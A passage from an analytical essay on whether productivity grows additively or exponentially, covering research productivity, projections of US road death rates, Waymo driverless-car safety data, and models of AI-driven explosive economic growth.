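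The weight on the additive model stayed near 0.1 until about the 1970s. Growth before the First World War was too slow to distinguish the two models, and the acceleration of the 1930s looked exponential. An economist writing in 1957, when Robert Solow first calculated the American series, had no good reason to prefer the additive model. After that, the series did not bend upwards as the exponential model predicted. The weight rose, apart from a dip in the 2000s, and was close to 1 in 2022. The additive model's typical ten-year error was 0.26 on the scale where 1890 is 1, compared with 0.40 for the exponential model.

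Professional forecasters seem to have reached the same view without the formal model. Their ten-year forecasts of output per hour since 1992 imply a path for productivity much closer to the additive model's, though the additive model was more accurate when the two differed. Forecasts by the White House's economic advisers were also close to the additive model's until 2017–21, when they became too optimistic.

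Since 1950 the additive model has also done better in 22 of 23 countries. The exception is Ireland according to the text, but the table of errors suggests it is Greece. Neither model clearly fits China's record better, because its productivity barely grew before about 1980 and then accelerated sharply, much as America's did around 1930.

Callum Jones and colleagues accept that a curve between a straight line and an exponential could fit as well as their model does. In the abstract of their National Bureau of Economic Research version, they also word their claim more carefully, calling American growth "conditionally additive".

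### Volatility and the longer record

*Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied sharply to Philippon's 2022 paper. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another. For American productivity since 1954, the post calculates a ratio of about 50 in favour of the additive model. This is less decisive than it looks, because almost all of the ratio comes from how the models treat random shocks.

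Productivity growth has become steadier since the 1950s. The additive model predicts this because its shocks have a constant absolute size, so they shrink as percentages when productivity rises. In the ordinary exponential model, shocks keep the same percentage size, so it fits much worse because it predicts volatility that did not occur. When the post allows volatility to decline in both models, the ratio in favour of the additive model drops to 1.56, which would move someone from even odds to 61 per cent.

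The 2026 paper partly answers this. In a version that lets the size of the shocks change three times in each model, the weight on the additive model still ends close to 1. The comparison of typical errors, 0.26 against 0.40, also does not depend on how much uncertainty each model predicted. But ten-year forecasts made in successive years share nine of their ten years, so one disappointing decade counts against a model many times. The damping factor offsets some of this repeated counting, but it is hard to say whether it offsets enough. The evidence since the war probably favours equal steps by more than 1.56 to 1, but a weight close to 1 overstates how much two or three independent generations of data can show.

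Over longer periods, the evidence favors the exponential model. Philippon's additive account of British history since before 1650 needs three breaks, each with its own step and volatility, and a line with enough bends can fit almost any curve. *Report likelihood ratios* gave an exponential model the same three breaks and the same number of adjustable parameters, and it beat the additive model by a factor of 3,742. According to the post, the exact figure is unreliable because the software may have missed the best version of either model.

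A commenter on *Is growth linear, not exponential?* supports the same point with a simulation of 133 years of productivity, growing exponentially at 0.7 per cent a year with random shocks. A line with one bend consistently fitted the simulated data better than an exponential curve did, even though the underlying growth was exponential. The commenter also objects that countries catching up with the leaders are expected to slow down, so growth in Taiwan and similar economies provides little evidence about growth at the frontier.

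In The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, Crawford finds Philippon persuasive for the twentieth century, but objects that nobody has explained the timing or size of the breaks, which account for most growth over the long run. He also asks why computers have not produced one. If electrification took until the 1930s to produce a break, computing may still do so, but the additive model gives no way to tell.

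### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

A different test of progress looks at how much effort it takes. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an equation common in growth theory:

growth = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here is the percentage growth per researcher. If growth holds steady while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity halves.

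Their best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, but by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers to achieve that as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7 per cent a year, and the industry had to double its research roughly every decade to keep the same pace. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which disputes the conclusion, summarises the other main results. Yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them rose between 6-fold and 24-fold. Across the economy, research effort has grown 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

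Whether productivity growth is slowing also depends on the choice of scale. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of a constant percentage as the benchmark, and Philippon cites a critique by Alexey Guzey and others that makes the same objection. For chips, counting the transistors added each year instead of the percentage increase completely changes the answer. At one doubling every two years, the number added annually grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher was adding more than 100,000 times as many in 2014 as in 1971.

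But the objection doesn't account for the other cases, where each researcher adds less even in absolute terms. Crop yields grew by 1.5 per cent a year, so over forty years both the yields and the yearly addition to them rose by about 80 per cent. Research rose at least sixfold, so each researcher added less than a third as much as in 1969. In the economy as a whole, productivity has grown in equal steps since the 1930s while research has risen 20-fold, so each researcher now adds about a twentieth of what one added then. Philippon accepts that his model doesn't explain this decline.

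Asterisk objects instead that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from results rather than observing them, so a new seed that farmers are too cautious to plant counts as a failure of research. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counts patents, using 45 years of records on American firms. It finds that patents per unit of research have risen on average. In the 2025 version, as Asterisk reports it, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending was 50 per cent higher than in 1977, though the data are too noisy to be sure of an increase. Breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

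Fort and colleagues find that firms that patent more still become more productive, by about as much as they used to. The growth that patents don't account for has declined. Asterisk attributes the decline to weaker competition, citing evidence that less productive American firms have gained market share from more productive ones. That shift would lower economy-wide productivity even if every firm kept improving at the old pace.

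Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms also file them to protect themselves in court or to block rivals. The same study found that the stock market's valuation of the average patent has fallen. Asterisk reads this as a sign that markets reward good technology less than before, but it could equally mean that the average idea has become less useful, as Bloom and colleagues would expect. The patent evidence makes it doubtful that research has become 20 times less productive, but it doesn't show that research is as productive as ever.

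### What the results imply for incomes

If productivity keeps rising by equal amounts, incomes will rise by increasing amounts, because more productive economies also accumulate more capital per worker. In Philippon's model, doubling total factor productivity eventually multiplies output per hour by about 2.7. Around 2010, output per full-time worker was rising by about $1,560 a year, and later increases should be larger. Philippon forecasts that American output will rise by 59 per cent in the forty years to 2060 if population is held constant, compared with 100 per cent under the exponential model.

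Larger gains in income need not bring larger gains in wellbeing, because extra money matters less to richer people. Economists often assume that equal percentage rises in income bring equal benefits. On that assumption, percentage growth is the right measure of the benefit to people, even if the additive scale is right for invention. The yearly step in productivity fell from 2.45 per cent of that year's level in 1947 to about 0.9 per cent in 2019, so a year's progress was worth little more than a third as much to the average person. The additive model therefore describes a slowdown in the third sense of "slowing", a smaller benefit to people. If new products keep extra money useful, as Trammell argues, this slowdown would be smaller, though by an unknown amount.

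If Bloom and colleagues are right, percentage growth can continue as long as research effort grows fast enough. A country can increase its research for a long time by training more scientists, but the share of people doing research can't rise above 100 per cent. Once that share levels off, growth will depend on a larger population or on machines that do part of the research. If Fort and colleagues are right instead, better competition could raise incomes without any new ideas.

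None of these explanations involves a measure close to zero. Productivity was no nearer a limit in 2020 than in 1920. Slow productivity growth is therefore evidence for the stagnation thesis, if percentage growth is the right measure, but not for the argument from diminishing gains.

The closest parallel to that argument is in the workforce. Philippon counts education as part of productivity, and the expansion of schooling in the twentieth century may be impossible to repeat. He also cites research attributing 20 to 40 per cent of the growth in American output per worker over sixty years to the better use of talent, as women and black men entered professions that had been largely closed to them. A country can remove such a barrier only once, and if these gains run out, productivity could rise by a smaller amount each year, although it would still have no upper limit.

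## How much future improvement the argument leaves room for

The American road death rate was 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, so it can fall by at most another 1.10, compared with a fall of 14.65 between 1920 and 1940. No invention can raise that limit, but it applies only to this measure. It doesn't show how quickly the remaining deaths will fall or how much the rest of life can improve, which would have to be forecast.

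### Road deaths in 2045

The table projects the rate from 2025 to 2045 using the pace of change in several earlier periods. The last column assumes that Americans drive as far as they did in 2025, about 3.3 trillion miles.

| Pace of decline | Per year | Rate in 2045 | Fall from 2025 | Deaths in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2000–20 | 0.7% | 0.96 | 0.14 | 32,100 |
| United States, 2000–19 | 1.7% | 0.78 | 0.32 | 26,100 |
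| United States, 1920–40 | 4.3% | 0.47 | 0.63 | 15,600 |
| Norway, 2000–24 | 7.1% | 0.27 | 0.83 | 8,900 |

At the 1920–40 pace, the United States would reach roughly Britain's present rate, about 0.45, in 2045. At the 2000–20 pace, its rate in that year would still be twice Britain's present rate and three times Norway's, which is about 0.31.

Some American states already have rates of around 0.5. NHTSA estimates the 2025 rate at 0.57 in Massachusetts and 0.47 in Rhode Island, though Rhode Island had only 37 deaths and its rate was 0.68 the year before. At the Massachusetts rate, about 18,900 people would have died nationwide in 2025 instead of 36,640.

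The 2000–20 pace is probably too pessimistic, because that period ends in the pandemic. The 2000–19 pace seems to me a better guess at what will happen without any big change, since vehicle equipment and seat belts alone were cutting the rate about that fast. On the slowest path, deaths could even rise, to about 38,400 in 2045 if traffic keeps growing by 0.9 per cent a year, as it did in 2025.

Even ending road deaths altogether would lower the rate by less than it fell in any of the four twenty-year periods between 1920 and 2000. But three of the four paths in the table would lower it by more than the 0.19 it fell between 2000 and 2020.

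### What ending road deaths would be worth

Preventing all 36,640 deaths would be worth about $520 billion a year at the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per statistical life. That is 16 cents for every mile driven, or 1.7 per cent of a GDP of about $31 trillion.

The true total could be much lower. If publication bias has inflated the value of a statistical life as much as Doucouliagos and colleagues found, the total is between $110 billion and $150 billion, less than 0.5% of GDP. The definition of a road death matters less, since the count in the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* is only about 10% higher than NHTSA's.

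Injuries and damage account for more of the harm from crashes than deaths do. NHTSA estimated the total harm from US crashes in 2019 at nearly $1.4 trillion, or between 6 and 7 per cent of that year's GDP. This included $340 billion in direct costs such as medical care, lost work and damaged vehicles. The rest was mostly NHTSA's valuation of lost life, pain and disability.

By these official values, eliminating all road crashes would be worth about as much as three years of ordinary economic growth, but this gain could happen only once. Little of the benefit would show up in GDP, which counts hospital bills and car repairs as output.

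Eliminating the remaining risk may become more valuable even as the risk shrinks. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and the value of a statistical life grows at the same rate, it will be about $21 million in 2045, in today's prices. The 32,100 deaths on the slowest path would then mean a loss of about $680 billion a year, compared with $520 billion now.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

If a low risk is hard to reduce, a new safety technology should remove only a small share of it. Driverless taxis now provide a test. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, a sister company of Google, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes the comparison below. The last column gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the number of Waymo crashes and assuming that the human benchmark is exact.

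| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 77–85% |

The first row is based on 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. All the figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault and include injuries to people outside the Waymo vehicle.

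The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage counts for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways, where it has driven little, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods its taxis use most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. The human rate for serious crashes has no such adjustment, so if anything it is too low.

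Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently with 56.7 million miles of data, but a company's account of its own safety still needs an outside check. The best one so far is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute's researchers reviewed the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, then judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22 per cent of the rest to the police.

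Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same cities. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent. The researchers also had to judge which crashes counted as reportable, which adds uncertainty. Injury crashes were 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. But the overall result varied by city, from 76 per cent lower in Phoenix to 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

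The age of the cars explains very little of the difference between Waymo's new taxis and the benchmark, which includes old cars with worse equipment. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92 per cent lower for Waymo than for human drivers in general, and 90 per cent lower than for people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

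In many of the remaining crashes, another driver runs into the taxi. Waymo's injury crashes at junctions were 96 per cent below the benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below it and made up almost half of the total. According to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, the IIHS study found that Waymo's taxis rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were themselves rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. If driverless cars replaced more human drivers, rear-end crashes should become less common.

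The comparison has limits. None of the five areas gets much snow. The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the gap between Waymo and a careful, sober driver is smaller than the table shows. Nobody can say whether other companies do as well, because they do not publish how far their cars drive.

Even so, a reduction of about four fifths is proportionally larger than the fall in the national death rate between 1920 and 1940, and the human drivers in the comparison already had seat belts, air bags and stability control. This is strong evidence that each further percentage cut in a low risk need not be harder than the last, at least for injuries on city streets.

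### Why deaths take longer to measure

In 2019 American roads had 84 injuries and 1.11 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. At those rates, a fleet would have to drive about 75 times as far to record a given number of deaths as to record the same number of injuries. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's report for the research organisation RAND, concluded that proving the reliability of driverless cars would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

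The lowest of these distances applies to a fleet that has no fatal crashes at all. If driverless cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of completing m hundred million miles without a death would be

e^(−1.09 × m)

A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet would therefore have to drive that far without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the 275 million figure from RAND.

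Waymo's total was just short of that distance in June 2026, but the company does not publish deaths as a separate category. It says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. If its cars cause 80 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, they would cause about one death in 500 million miles, compared with about 5.5 for human drivers. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have one death or none over that distance less than 3 per cent of the time, so such a result would be fairly convincing evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 500 million in the summer of 2027. A reduction of only 20 per cent would take between 5 and 10 billion miles to detect, depending on the test.

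The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark for a fleet that works only in certain cities, since where and when the fleet drives could make it look much safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, calculated fatal crash rates for the 50 largest American urban areas. The rate was 7.5 times as high in Memphis as in Boston, 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, and 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as during the day on weekdays.

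The evidence on deaths is still indirect. Waymo's engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with their software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own simulations, and injuries on real roads are better evidence.

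### How fast driverless cars could spread

Driverless cars are still too rare to affect the national death rate. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week and estimates that this prevents one serious crash every eight days. All American traffic covers about 64 billion miles a week, about 16,000 times as much. To account for a tenth of that traffic, driverless fleets would have to drive about 1,600 times as many miles as Waymo does now. If their mileage doubled every year, that would take between ten and eleven years.

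If driverless cars do cause 80 per cent fewer deaths per mile, their effect on the national rate is simple to work out:

percentage cut in the national rate = 80% × their share of all driving

If they did a tenth of all driving, they would lower the rate by 8 per cent, from 1.10 to about 1.01. With no other improvement, they would have to do 72 per cent of all driving by 2045 to match the 57 per cent fall of 1920–40. If the rate for everyone else kept falling at the pace of 2000–20, they would still have to do 64 per cent.

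Past safety equipment took decades to spread. Engineers proposed air bags in the 1950s, General Motors first sold cars with them in the early 1970s, and frontal air bags had saved 50,457 American lives by 2017, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. Early designs had also killed about 320 people by 2009. Americans buy roughly 16 million new cars and light trucks a year and keep more than 250 million on the road, so replacing them all would take over fifteen years even if every new one were driverless.

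Driverless taxis could replace human driving faster than driverless private cars, since each taxi covers several times the distance in a year. But taxis need many customers close together, and the death rate is highest outside the big cities. Even if most city trips become driverless, people might therefore still drive many of the deadliest miles.

Cheap driverless travel could also lead people to travel more, but they would have to travel more than five times as far to cancel the benefit of 82 per cent fewer injury crashes.

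Regulators can also affect how quickly road safety improves. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a model in which allowing driverless cars as soon as they are better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over thirty years. At the 2025 rate of deaths, about 1.1 million Americans would die on the roads in that time.

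A return to the 1920–40 pace by 2045 is therefore possible, but it is not the most likely outcome, because it would take nearly two decades of very fast growth in a business that still operates in only a few cities.

### Room left in other parts of life

The main benefit of driverless cars may be the time they free for drivers, which a chart of road deaths would not show. If they average 30 miles an hour, Americans spend about 110 billion hours a year driving, or nearly an hour a day for each person in the country. If drivers would pay $5 an hour to read or sleep instead, freeing that time would be worth $550 billion a year, slightly more than the official value of ending all road deaths.

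Disease leaves far more room for improvement than road crashes. About 3 million Americans die each year, little more than 1 per cent of them in crashes. Cutting deaths from all other causes by 1.2 per cent would save as many lives as eliminating road deaths. The comparison somewhat overstates medicine's advantage, because people who die on the roads are younger on average and lose more years of life. Nobody can predict from past death rates whether treatments that slow ageing will succeed.

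How much working life can still improve depends on what one counts. Gordon's count of unpleasant jobs suggests that most of the gain has already happened. But a full-time job still takes about 1,800 of the roughly 5,800 hours that a person is awake each year. Plenty of people like their work, and some would be miserable without it. Still, if full-time workers would rather spend even a third of those hours on something else, technology could free up 600 hours a year for each of them, which would be a large gain.

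About 90 per cent of road deaths happen in poorer countries, which have much more room for improvement. Stobbe (2026), in *Rich countries have cut road deaths by more than 30%*, reports the World Health Organization's estimate that crashes killed more than 1.1 million people worldwide in 2025. Crashes are the leading cause of death for people aged 5 to 29. Halving road deaths in poorer countries would save around 500,000 lives a year, about fourteen times the number who die on American roads.

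Much of that gain would not require new technology. Seat-belt laws and air bags are less common in poorer countries, and safety measures have often failed to keep up with the growth of cities and traffic. Global road deaths fell by 21 per cent between 2011 and 2025, according to the WHO.

### AI and economic growth

Artificial intelligence is the main reason to expect faster growth at the frontier, though its effects on the economy so far are modest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate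 at the low end of the range over the previous two years.

Some economists expect much more improvement once AI can do most of the work that people do. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as world output rising by 30 per cent a year, which would double it in less than three years. They estimate about a 50 per cent chance of widespread automation followed by such growth by the end of the century.

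Their main argument is that a country can't easily increase its number of workers, but it can build more machines. If machines can do the work of people, including research, then more output pays for more machines, which produce still more output. They write output as

Y = A × K^β

where A is productivity and K is the stock of machines, including those that replace workers. Suppose that a country doubles both its machines and its research. With β at 0.7, the extra machines raise output by 62 per cent. By the estimates of Bloom and colleagues, the extra research eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent. Together they multiply output by 2.03. Since output slightly more than doubles each time, growth speeds up. If β were below 0.68, output would less than double and this process would not take off.

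Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth does not require better technology if AI workers are cheap enough. In their simplest model, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if the cost of an AI that can replace one worker is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. If they save a fifth, the limit is about $15,000. That is also the authors' estimate of the cost, at 2023 prices, of enough computing power to match a human brain. The estimate of what the brain does is very uncertain. If matching it took ten times as much computing, people would have to save their entire output to reach 30 per cent, unless computing became cheaper.

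The most convincing objection is that a few tasks may be hard to automate and hold back everything else. If a product takes ten hours of work to make and AI learns to do eight of them at almost no cost, people still have to do the other two, so output per hour of human work rises fivefold and then stops rising. Spread over twenty years, this would be growth of more than 8 per cent a year, several times the usual rate but far short of 30 per cent. The limit would disappear only if AI could do the last two hours as well.

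Governments might also restrict AI, and land or energy might run short. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that restrictions would need lasting global cooperation, and that people who expect shortages rarely work out how much growth those shortages would still allow. That complaint is fair, but their own models go far beyond the conditions economists have been able to test, as they acknowledge. In Philippon's data, even electricity and the internal combustion engine increased the amount productivity rose each year only once. Furman's estimates don't settle the question, because they describe an economy in which people still do most of the work.

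Some of this disagreement is about history. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace part of the optimistic case to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Like Crawford, he expects each technology to level off, but he argues that its successors keep overall progress accelerating. They also cite the historian Henry Adams, who noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That prediction was wrong, at least as measured by American total factor productivity, which grew by 0.8 per cent in 2025.
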